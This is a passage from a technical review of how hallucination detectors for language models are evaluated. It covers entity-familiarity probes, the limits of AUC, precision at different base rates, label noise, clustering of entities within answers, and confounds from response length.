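HaluBench is more favourable to probes. SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached an AUC of about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. However, the AUC for text similarity is 0.77 in the main table but about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. If 0.77 is right, wording may help detection on HaluBench too, even without answers in the prompt.

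The poor results for methods based on repeated samples also need checking. According to an appendix, all text generation used greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest token. Ten samples would be almost identical, and SelfCheckGPT would have little disagreement to measure. The main text describes the samples as random, so it is unclear which is right. Several of the other methods are reimplementations, which may not perform as well as the originals.

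Defenders of entity probes can reply more directly that *PARALLAX* scores whole responses, and that RAGTruth tests whether a response is faithful to the documents supplied. Recognising names helps little with that, because an incorrect answer can still contain a real name or date. Obeso and colleagues scored entities in answers that models had written freely, with no correct answer in the prompt, so the leak in HaluEval cannot explain their AUCs. But they compared their probes mainly with uncertainty scores, which do not show how well a classifier could do using only the words of each entity.

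### Authorship and other surface cues

Writing style can also reveal which answers in a test set are hallucinated. MedHallu pairs correct answers written by people with hallucinated ones written by a language model, so a detector could learn to recognise machine-written text instead of hallucinations. In one example from *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026), GPTZero rated the hallucinated answer 72% likely to be AI-written and the human-written one 3%, although their wording is very similar.

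To remove this cue, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers and then introduce one small factual error into each. The resulting benchmark, MedFabric, has 646 pairs of answers. The two answers in a pair have a median similarity of 0.95 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A classifier that used only surface features separated correct from false answers 80–88% of the time on MedHallu, but only 31–56% on MedFabric.

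A result as low as 31% is odd, since random guessing would get about 50%. One possible cause is that the two answers in a pair are nearly identical. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the classifier will tend to give the test answer the other answer's label, which is always wrong. The results still show that the surface cues in MedHallu do not carry over to MedFabric.

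Language models and trained classifiers also did badly on MedFabric. Kwok and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for false ones. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 33.3%. Without a source to consult, GPT-4o did best, at 60.2%. A probe on hidden states scored 36.8%. Three annotators with biomedical training scored 53.3% by majority vote, even though they had a relevant passage to consult.

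MedFabric is difficult partly by design. It includes a false answer only if a language model judge preferred it to the correct one, which removed the errors that such a judge could catch. Reviewers also confirmed a factual error in only 85.8% of a sample of 120 pairs, and most of the others contained additions that the source neither supported nor contradicted. Scores on MedFabric are therefore likely to be lower than scores on errors that models make in ordinary use.

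Most of the errors also differ from fabricated entities. In 54% of the pairs, GPT-4o replaced one term with another, such as the signalling protein TNF-α with IL-6. Both proteins exist, so a detector that recognised every real protein would still miss the error.

Differences in authorship cannot explain the results on Obeso and colleagues' long answers, because the same model wrote the genuine and fabricated items, often in the same paragraph. Other surface cues might explain them, such as response length or the word types and sentence positions linked to errors in HalluEntity. A fair test of a probe would therefore compare it with a classifier that is given the same text but no activations.

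### Real names, invented names and spelling

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) ran this kind of comparison on names. The data set has 240 invented names and the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, chosen to cover the full range of Wikipedia page views. Brzezinka searched for each invented name to check that it did not exist, and matched the two groups for length in tokens.

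Brzezinka tested a linear probe that read the model's hidden state at the end of a question such as "Who is this person?", before the model began to answer. The test used 240 real and 80 invented names that were not in the probe's training data. The table gives AUCs for distinguishing real names from invented ones and for predicting which real entities the model would mostly get wrong, with semantic entropy for comparison.

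| Model | Invented names, probe | Invented names, semantic entropy | Wrong answers, probe | Wrong answers, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |

A classifier that used only short sequences of letters had an AUC of up to 0.786 on the invented names. The probes' AUCs were 0.07 to 0.15 higher, so spelling does not account for everything they detect. But spelling alone achieved two-thirds to four-fifths of the probes' improvement over chance, so a probe's AUC of 0.859 may not be due entirely to the model's knowledge of who exists.

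The names came from a procedure for generating plausible Polish names, not from a model's fabrications. A model builds names from pieces to which it assigns high probability, so its fabricated names could be harder to distinguish from real ones by spelling. They could also be easier to distinguish if the model reuses the same few surnames. The 0.786 is a reason to run a spelling baseline on model-written names, but it doesn't estimate the result.

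The probe was less consistent at predicting wrong answers, which is a different task. Gemma often refused to answer, and the judge usually counted refusals as correct, so the probe's score of 0.409 on Gemma is hard to interpret. Its score of 0.914 on Qwen is very uncertain because Qwen gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real entities.

Qwen's activations separated real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.859, even though its output contained almost nothing accurate about the real people. Activations can evidently reflect whether a name is real even when the model can't produce accurate facts about the person. This may also explain why semantic entropy did so badly on invented names. If the model's answers about most real people are also guesses, they will vary for both real and invented names.

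In Bielik, a family of models trained mainly on Polish, the probe's familiarity score tended to rise with a person's page views (the rank correlation was 0.57 for the 11B model), so little-known real people looked more like invented ones. The correlation was only about 0.1 for Gemma and Qwen. Brzezinka compared the PLLuM models with the ones they were built from and found that further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. This suggests that the score partly reflects how much text about a person was in the model's training data.

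### Invented entities and misused real ones

Familiarity may be enough to detect an invented name. A detector does not need any information about chemistry at Durham to flag Tobias Renwick-Hale. He cannot have appeared in accurate training data, so a low familiarity score is good evidence that he is invented, as long as most of the real people in the test are reasonably well known.

Suppose the biography also says that Marlowe won the Davy Medal, a real prize for chemists that she never won. The medal is equally familiar whether the sentence is true or false, so a detector that relies on the familiarity of names will give it a low score. That score is correct if the question is whether the medal exists, but it is a missed error under labels like those of Obeso and colleagues, which also require each entity to be right in its context.

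The effect on AUC is simple to calculate. If a share q of the items labelled hallucinated are wholly invented and the rest are real but misused, then

overall AUC = q × AUC on invented items + (1 − q) × AUC on misused items

Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 for their LoRA probe on Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that identified invented names perfectly but was at chance on misused real ones could reach that score only if at least 78% of the hallucinated items were wholly invented. That seems unlikely, because many of the items are dates, which are never wholly invented. The probes worked about as well on dates as on people and organisations, so they must detect something besides unfamiliar names.

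This result is consistent with the sceptics' argument about recall. A model that can't recall when Marlowe left Leeds has to guess the year, and a probe may detect the guess even though 1931 is a familiar date. Cheang and colleagues found this pattern with unassociated hallucinations, using questions that included dates of birth. On this account, a probe can find many misused real entities, as long as the model was guessing when it wrote them.

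A detector that relies on repeated samples or hidden states would miss errors that come from a strong association. If most of the chemists in the training data who resemble Marlowe studied at Cambridge, the model may confidently say that she did too. Repeated samples would probably agree, and the hidden states would look like those of a correct answer. Outside records have the clearest advantage on these errors. On MedFabric, GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 60.2% to 91.3% when Kwok and colleagues gave it the passage that settled the question, but fell to 47.2% when the passage was about something else, so the lookup has to find the right record.

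Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting AUC separately for associated and unassociated hallucinations. For long answers, a simpler first step would be to record whether each hallucinated item exists. A labelling model that already searches the web for every entity could record this during the same search, and the results would show how much of a probe's AUC comes from invented names.

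## What an AUC figure leaves out

AUC is popular for good reasons. Calculating it requires no threshold, so researchers can compare two detectors before deciding how many false alarms to accept. It also does not depend on the base rate. Replacing each of the four genuine entities in Edith Marlowe's biography with ten copies with the same score would give 120 pairs instead of 12. The detector would order 100 of them correctly instead of 10, so the AUC would still be 0.83.

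An AUC does not show how many of a detector's flags are right at a given threshold and base rate, which is what someone using the detector needs to know. It also does not show how accurate the test's labels were, how many independent answers the test contained, or how easy its genuine items were to recognise.

### How often a flag is right

Precision follows from the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate:

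precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

On LongFact, the LoRA probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.905 and caught 72.3% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 entities.

| Base rate | Fabricated entities caught | Genuine entities flagged | Precision |
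|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 217 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 76% |
| 5% | 36 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 28% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% |

The AUC is 0.905 in every row. At a base rate of 30%, a reader could reasonably treat a flag as a probable error, but at 1%, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. The lower rows may even understate the share of false alarms, because when a model rarely fabricates, its fabrications may be harder to detect.

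Both ends of the table are realistic. Gemini could not confirm 34.5% of the entities in the LongFact++ answers that Prasad and colleagues collected from Gemma 3 12B. Zhao and colleagues audited published papers and attributed at most about 2% of the references to hallucination.

At low base rates, only the far left of the ROC curve matters. Suppose 1% of entities are fabricated and a detector catches half of them. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate has to be about 0.5%. The part of the curve up to that rate covers 1/200 of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.005 to the AUC. Two detectors could therefore have nearly the same AUC even if, at that false positive rate, one catches most fabricated entities and the other catches almost none.

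Detectors with similar AUCs can also differ in recall at less strict thresholds. On Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers, entropy and semantic entropy had almost identical AUCs (0.712 and 0.714), but at a 10% false positive rate entropy caught 30% of hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%. On MATH, the LoRA probe for the same model had a higher AUC than the linear probe (0.875 against 0.864) but caught fewer wrong solutions at the same false positive rate (65% against 69%).

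### Measures for other purposes

Average precision, a common way to calculate the AUPRC, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It is the mean of the precisions at each fabricated item, counting down from the highest score. In Marlowe's biography, the fabricated entities rank first, third and fourth, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4 and their average is 0.81. With ten copies of each genuine entity, the precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, so the extra false alarms lower the average to 0.47 but leave the AUC unchanged.

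*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for nine detectors, tested on answers from five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. For one model, Lingshu-32B, the team scored each answer by its average token entropy and by its highest token entropy. The AUCs were 0.746 and 0.747, but the AUPRCs were 0.748 and 0.620. Both scores ranked the same answers, so the base rate cannot explain the difference in AUPRC. The answers with the highest average entropy must have been hallucinated more often than those with the highest single-token entropy.

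An AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate. For the model MedGemma-4B, the detector RadFlag had an AUPRC of 0.73. Random scores would have done slightly better, because 76.5% of the model's answers were hallucinated. RadFlag's AUC of 0.37 shows that it tended to rank hallucinated answers below correct ones.

Partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate, is more useful when false alarms must be rare but the base rate is unknown or likely to change. Dividing this area by the chosen rate gives the average recall over that range. In the biography, recall is 1/3 at every false positive rate below 1/4, so the average up to that point is 1/3, compared with 1/8 for random scores. Most of the full AUC of 0.83 comes from thresholds that flag Edith Marlowe.

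None of these measures shows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fabrication. That property is called calibration, and it matters when software shows the score to a user or combines it with other evidence. One way to assess it is the Brier score, which also reflects how well the scores separate fabricated items from genuine ones:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each item's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a fabricated item and 0 for a genuine one, so lower values are better. The seven scores in the biography give a Brier score of 0.17. Dividing them all by ten leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the Brier score to 0.38.

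Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector is calibrated on text in which 30% of entities are fabricated, and it gives an entity a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In text with a base rate of 5%, the prior odds of fabrication are about an eighth as high, so the same score corresponds to odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%. This correction assumes that genuine and fabricated entities each have the same distribution of scores as before.

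| Measure | Depends on base rate | Result for random or constant scores | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | No | 0.5 | Comparing rankings across all thresholds |
| Average precision | Yes | About the base rate | Checking items from the top of a ranked list |
| Partial AUC up to 10% false positives, scaled | No | 0.05 | Comparing detectors when false alarms must be rare |
| R@0.1 | No | 0.10 | Describing one possible threshold |
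| Brier score | Yes | Base rate × (1 − base rate) for the best constant score | Judging scores that people will read as probabilities |

### Errors in the labels

All of these measures compare scores with labels, and the labels can be wrong. For AUC, the effect of random errors has a simple formula. Let *a* be the share of items labelled fabricated that are really genuine, and *b* the share of items labelled genuine that are really fabricated. Let *A* be the AUC that the detector would have with perfect labels. Picking one item with each label gives four possibilities:

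| Item labelled fabricated is really | Item labelled genuine is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Genuine | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Fabricated | Fabricated | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Genuine | Genuine | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Genuine | Fabricated | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

observed AUC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b) ÷ 2

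The chance of ½ in the middle rows assumes that, among items truly of the same kind, labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Under that assumption, errors pull the AUC towards 0.5, and even a perfect detector has a measured AUC of only 1 − (a + b)/2.

Obeso and colleagues do not calculate this ceiling, but it can be estimated from their test with planted errors, which found 80.6% recall and a 15.8% false positive rate. If half of the scored entities were fabricated and both rates applied to them, *a* would be 0.16 and *b* would be 0.19. A perfect detector would then have an observed AUC of 0.82, and no other base rate would give a higher figure. The probe's AUC of 0.905 is above that ceiling, so under these assumptions it would be impossible if the labeling errors were unrelated to the probe's scores.

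This calculation is too pessimistic. The only planted errors Claude missed were ones it never extracted, and the AUC excludes those. In this test, *b* is therefore close to zero for scored entities, and only false alarms matter. The ceiling then depends strongly on the base rate.

| Scored entities really fabricated | Scored entities labelled fabricated | a | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
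| 50% | 58% | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A perfect detector could reach an AUC of 0.90 only if at least 39% of the scored entities were really fabricated, and an imperfect one would need more. A share that high is possible, since the prompts encouraged the model to give many details. But Claude would then have labelled almost half of all entities as fabricated, well above the 34.5% in Prasad and colleagues' data. If the labelled share was closer to 34.5%, there are two likely explanations for the 0.90.

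One possibility is that Claude labels natural answers more accurately than the planted-error test suggests. Obeso and colleagues expect the reverse, but the test may overstate Claude's false alarms. Each passage contained about nine planted errors, and Claude had to judge whether every entity was right in its context. Changing the name of a prize may make the unaltered year beside it wrong too, and if Claude flagged that year, it would count as a false alarm.

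The other explanation is that the probe has learned Claude's mistakes. Claude labelled both the training and the test answers. If it tends to label real people with little web presence as fabricated, the probe can learn to give such people high scores, and those scores will count as correct on the test. Claude's errors are then related to the probe's scores, so the formula no longer applies and the observed AUC can exceed the ceiling.

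To test whether the probe has learned Claude's labelling mistakes, people could recheck a few hundred randomly chosen test entities without seeing the labels or scores. If Claude's labels are accurate, they will confirm most of them and the AUC will hardly change. If the probe has learned Claude's mistakes, many entities labelled fabricated will turn out to be genuine, and correcting the labels will lower the AUC. A more direct check would use only the entities that people confirm as genuine. If the probe gives higher scores to the ones Claude labelled fabricated than to the ones Claude labelled genuine, the probe and Claude share mistakes.

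The existing checks do not rule out that the probes learned labelling mistakes. The team's human audit found 84% agreement with the labels. If the person was always right and errors were equally common under both labels, a probe that had not learned those errors could reach an AUC of at most 0.84, but 50 entities are too few to rely on. The relabelling by Claude Opus 4 is more informative. A probe that had learned mistakes peculiar to Claude Sonnet 4 should have done worse on Opus's labels, but the probes did slightly better. They therefore probably did not learn Sonnet's individual mistakes, but they may have learned mistakes that both models make, such as rejecting anything that a web search does not find.

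Shared mistakes can have a large effect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. Trained annotators checked whether the documents supported each answer. The researchers then scored the same detectors against these human labels and against several flawed sets of labels. One flawed set had 15% of its labels flipped at random, and another used labels from a language model judge that was right 74.9% of the time.

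The table shows each detector's accuracy on the three sets. The last column gives the accuracy expected on the judge's labels if the judge's errors were unrelated to the detector's.

| Detector | Human labels | 15% random flips | Judge's labels | Judge's labels, if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with examples | 0.738 | 0.656 | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Judge with optimized prompt | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.913 | 0.61 |
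| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.757 | 0.578 | 0.747 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.685 | 0.61 |

The first two detectors use prompts developed from the labelling judge's prompt and, unsurprisingly, repeat many of its mistakes. Their measured accuracy is about 0.19 too high. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model also score higher than they would if their errors were unrelated to the judge's, even though the fine-tuned model was trained on human labels. Randomly flipping labels, by contrast, lowered every detector's accuracy.

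Chen and colleagues show that the direction of the bias depends on whether the detector and the labeller make the same mistakes. They do not report the case closest to Obeso and colleagues' probes, in which the same judge labels both the detector's training data and the test. Their results also concern a different task, judging whether a document supports an answer, so they cannot show how much the probes' AUCs are inflated.

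### Entities in the same answer

A test with 30,000 entities from 1,000 answers contains much less information than one with 30,000 unrelated entities, so its AUC is less precise. An obscure topic can lead a model to invent several names in one answer, and an invented book often comes with an invented publisher and date. Entities in the same answer also share context, which can raise or lower all their scores together.

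Survey statisticians use a simple approximation for the loss of information:

effective sample size = number of entities ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of entities in each answer and *ρ* is the correlation between two entities in the same answer. With 30 entities per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 30,000 entities are equivalent to about 7,700 independent ones. A confidence interval should therefore be about twice as wide as one that treats all 30,000 as independent. The formula applies exactly to averages and only roughly to an AUC, and the correlation of 0.1 is an illustration.

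A better method is to resample whole answers:

1. Draw answers at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep every entity in each answer drawn, and calculate the AUC.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two detectors, researchers should calculate both AUCs on each resample and find the confidence interval for the difference between them. If several answers concern the same topic, researchers should resample whole topics.

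Obeso and colleagues give no intervals for their main AUCs. Under the assumptions above, with 30% of entities fabricated, the interval around 0.90 would be roughly ±0.01. That uncertainty is too small to matter when comparing the LoRA probe (0.90) with semantic entropy (0.71) on Llama 3.3 70B, but it matters more for small differences, such as the 0.004 between two ways of training the LoRA probe.

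Lawal and colleagues tested their probe on 4,392 questions, 12 about each of 366 images. They kept all the questions about an image together when training the probe, to prevent leakage, but their significance test treats every question as independent, so its p-values are probably too small. The probe beat the next-best detector by 9.5 to 33.5 percentage points of AUC, so its lead would probably survive a test that accounted for this grouping.

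The grouping of entities into answers affects what the AUC measures as well as its precision. In a test with 1,000 answers of similar length, only about one in 1,000 pairs of an invented and a real entity comes from the same answer. The rest compare, for example, an invented supervisor in one biography with a real city in another. The AUC therefore barely reflects how well a detector separates invented from real entities within one answer, which is what someone reading that answer wants to know.

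A detector could do well at identifying which answers contain more fabricated entities and still fail completely at identifying which entities within an answer are fabricated. Suppose half the answers are about obscure topics and 50% of their entities are fabricated, while the other half are about familiar topics and 10% of their entities are fabricated. A detector that scores every entity in an obscure answer 1 and every other entity 0 has an AUC of 0.74. Within any one answer, all its scores are tied, so its AUC is 0.5.

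Researchers could calculate an AUC separately for each answer that contains both real and fabricated entities, then report the average alongside the usual AUC. Comparing the two would show how much of a detector's success comes from recognising difficult topics. Answers with only a few entities would give noisy AUCs, but the average over many answers could still be precise.

### Comparing results from different papers

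An AUC depends on which genuine items the fabricated ones are compared with. Suppose the detector also gave a score of 0 to each of eight ordinary words in Marlowe's biography, such as "she" and "under". This would add 24 correctly ordered pairs and raise the AUC from 10/12 to 34/36, or 0.94, although the detector would be no better at finding invented names. For this reason, token AUCs and entity AUCs are not comparable.

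The choice of hallucinations matters just as much. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a detector on three sets of answers. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model was told to write false answers, but 0.671 and 0.663 on two sets of mistakes that models made naturally. Within their own set, F1 was 0.725 when the supplied document was short and 0.504 when it was long, so a different mixture of documents would have changed the overall result.

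Papers can report different results even when they use the same detector, language model and questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity and semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, as Obeso and colleagues had done. The two teams got similar results for perplexity but very different ones for semantic entropy.

| | Obeso and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
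|---|---|---|
| AUC, perplexity | 0.902 | 0.910 |
| AUC, semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.709 |
| Answers sampled per question | 10 | 5 |
| Model that groups answers by meaning | GPT-4.1 | RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model |
| Probability of each group | Share of sampled answers | Weighted by the model's probabilities |
| Questions kept | Those answered correctly every time or wrongly every time | All except abstentions and invalid labels |

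Any of these choices could have contributed to the 0.20 gap. A reader of the first paper might conclude that repeated sampling is slightly better than token probabilities on short questions, while a reader of the second might conclude that it is much worse.

OpenHalDet attempts to remove such differences. It covers 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main language models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each dataset and model, every detector receives the same prompts and answers, and detectors that need repeated samples use the same five. GPT-4o mini labels each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention by comparing it with reference answers. The split between training and test data and the code that calculates the AUC are also the same for every detector.

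Its results show how little a reader can learn about a detector from a single AUC. SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states, had an AUC of 0.932 on Llama 3.1 8B's attempts to use software tools but 0.666 on its summaries. Broad families of detectors are also hard to rank. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUC was 0.661 for detectors that use only text, 0.665 for those that also use token probabilities and 0.659 for those that read internal activations. The last average includes methods with AUCs as different as MIND's 0.755 and CCS's 0.567. Some of the methods also learn from labelled examples in each dataset while others receive no training, so the comparison is uneven even when the test data is identical.

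OpenHalDet makes weak detectors look better by using the test set itself to decide whether a high or low score indicates hallucination. None of its published AUCs is below 0.50. If RadFlag were scored this way, its AUC of 0.37 on the endoscopy questions would become 0.63. The effect is largest on small test sets. Llama 3.2 3B has only 33 scored answers in the test set for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the published AUCs imply that these answers divide into groups of 10 and 23. Always choosing the direction with the higher AUC would give random scores an average AUC of about 0.59 on these answers.

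Li and colleagues give confidence intervals for some of the results. On HumanEval, perplexity had an AUC of 0.53, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.77. The intervals account only for the choice of test answers, not for variation from generating new answers, relabelling them or retraining a detector.

OpenHalDet scores whole responses, so it cannot show which detector is best at finding an invented name in a long answer. An equivalent benchmark for entities would have to specify where each entity begins and ends, how to combine token scores into entity scores, and whether a real name in a false statement counts as fabricated.

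## How much of the score is response length

A detector that scores whole responses can get a high AUC without using their content. Long responses mention more people, dates and books than short ones, so they have more chances to contain an invented one. Any score that rises with length benefits from this, even a simple word count. To find out how much of an AUC comes from length, researchers compare it with the AUC of a length-only baseline, which uses only the number of words, characters or tokens. They may also calculate a length-controlled AUC by matching responses on length, grouping them by length or adjusting for length statistically.

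### How length raises an AUC

Suppose a model invents 5% of the entities it names, whatever the topic and however long the response. The chance that a response with *n* entities contains at least one invented entity is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each entity independently has a 5% chance of being fabricated, the chance that a response contains at least one fabricated entity is 23% with 5 entities and 92% with 50. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 responses of each length.

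| Response | At least one fabrication | No fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 entities | 226 | 774 |
| 50 entities | 923 | 77 |

A detector that flags every long response and no short one catches 80% of the responses that contain a fabrication (923 of 1,149) and wrongly flags 9% of the others (77 of 851). Its AUC is 0.86.

The 0.86 comes from how the pairs divide by response length. In 73% of the pairs, the response with a fabrication is long and the one without is short, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both responses are the same length, so they tie. In the remaining 2%, the short response contains the fabrication, so the detector ranks them incorrectly. A detector that could recognise invented names could do better than this one on only about a quarter of the pairs.

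Many detectors' scores depend on response length because of how they combine token scores. If every token score is positive, as likelihood scores are, their sum rises with each additional token. The maximum also tends to rise, because a longer response has more chances to contain a token with an unusually high score. If each token in a truthful response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.9, the highest score will be above 0.9 in about 10% of truthful responses with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000.

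These false alarms lower the AUC only slightly if few long responses are truthful. In the example above, only 77 of the 1,000 long responses contain no fabrication, so raising the scores of all long responses helps far more often than it hurts. Obeso and colleagues scored each MATH solution by its highest-scoring token, so solution length in tokens would be a useful baseline for those results.

Averaging over tokens usually reduces the effect of length, but not for every kind of score. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) gives an example from detectors that use attention weights. If a model spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the tenth token would give a tenth of its attention to itself and the hundredth token a hundredth. The average weight that tokens give themselves would be 0.29 for a response of 10 tokens and 0.05 for one of 100, regardless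 of the responses' content.

### Labels that also depend on length

Length can affect the labels as well as the scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) studied this on three sets of short factual questions. Researchers often label answers to such questions automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as hallucinated.

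One of the team's examples is the question "When was Pride and Prejudice written?", with the reference answer "1813". The model answered in a full sentence of 12 words that ended in the right year. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the ROUGE-L score is

2 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The 12-word answer therefore scores 0.15 and counts as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, so does any correct answer of six or more words.

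Janiak and colleagues compared these labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. They also had people check 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. People confirmed 74% of the errors that GPT-4o mini flagged and 40% of those that ROUGE-L flagged. The table shows AUCs for Mistral 7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states differ between sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions the hidden states of one answer spread over.

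| Detector | AUC, ROUGE-L labels | AUC, GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Length is the best detector and semantic entropy the worst with ROUGE-L labels, but with GPT-4o mini's labels semantic entropy is the best and length comes fourth. The choice of labels also changes Mistral's measured accuracy, from 7.8% with ROUGE-L to 39.0% with GPT-4o mini.

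The paper's most quotable figure, a fall of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity, whose AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower value. Relative to the original value, the fall is 31%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B changed much less. Its perplexity AUC on the same questions was 0.709 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.700 with GPT-4o mini's.

In another experiment, the team repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. On NQ-Open, the AUC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one, 0.955 with two and 0.964 with four. The team did not name the detector in the results, but it may have been perplexity, since the starting figures for two of the three question sets match those for perplexity. The labels came from ROUGE-L, which gives correct answers lower scores when repetition makes them longer, so the labels probably changed along with the detector's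 scores.

If the detector was perplexity, the result may be even less meaningful than it looks. Longer answers from Mistral tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.42), which would normally suggest they are reliable, but ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as hallucinated. An AUC of 0.852 is hard to explain unless the team counted low perplexity as a sign of hallucination. None of the AUCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, although a dozen are within 0.02 of it, which also suggests the team chose whichever direction worked better.

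The general problem is that the scores and the labels share a length bias. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, credits Santilli and colleagues (2025) with showing that this bias distorts AUC rankings, because a detector whose score follows length gets a higher AUC for predicting the labelling method's mistakes.

Labelling errors that are more common in long answers can inflate the AUC of length. Suppose a model gives 1,000 short and 1,000 long answers, and 30% of each are wrong. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUC is 0.5. If the labelling method catches every wrong answer but also marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, 650 long answers and 300 short ones will be labelled "hallucinated", and length will have a measured AUC of 0.68. Labelling errors that were equally common in short and long answers would have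 left it at 0.5.

### Comparing detectors with length alone

Better labels lower the AUC of response length, but not always to chance. Janiak and colleagues repeated their tests with five example questions and answers in the prompt, which encouraged short replies. The table shows AUCs based on GPT-4o mini's labels, averaged over the three question sets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
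| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Entropy, adjusted for length | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that response length can rival complex detectors. This is true for Mistral, where only semantic entropy beat the average length of ten answers, but less so for Llama, where four of the five detectors beat it.

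Some of Llama's results may also reflect refusals, which the team counted as hallucinations even though a refusal need not contain a fabricated entity. A refusal is usually a whole sentence, while an answer may be a single name, so a detector can often separate the two by length. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals make up about 27% of the responses counted as hallucinations. For Mistral the share was only 5%, so refusals cannot explain much of its result.

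Dahlem and colleagues found that response length alone detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. In HaluEval, the shortest answers are almost never hallucinated, while about 99% of the longest quarter are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported the same AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval for their probe DRIFT, so length is another possible explanation for their result. In MedHallu, false answers tend to be slightly shorter than true ones. A detector that relies on length could therefore do very well on HaluEval and badly on MedHallu, even if it recognises errors equally well on both.

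Length can also reflect the kind of question asked. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on chest X-rays and found that length predicted hallucination with an AUC of up to 0.908. Responses with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for the others. But they had asked three kinds of question about each image. Asking whether one finding was present led to short answers with fairly few errors, while asking for a diagnosis led to long answers that nearly always contained an error.

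For Gemini 3 Flash, the hallucination rates were 20.8% for questions about one finding, 95.7% for open descriptions and 97.2% for diagnoses. These rates imply that a detector given only the kind of question would have an AUC of about 0.91, as high as the best result for length. Computing a separate AUC for each kind of question would show whether length helps detect hallucinations beyond what the kind of question already predicts.

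### Grouping and matching by length

A length-only baseline shows how well response length alone detects fabricated entities. It doesn't show whether another detector uses anything besides length, because two detectors can have the same AUC for different reasons. One way to check is to compare only responses of similar length.

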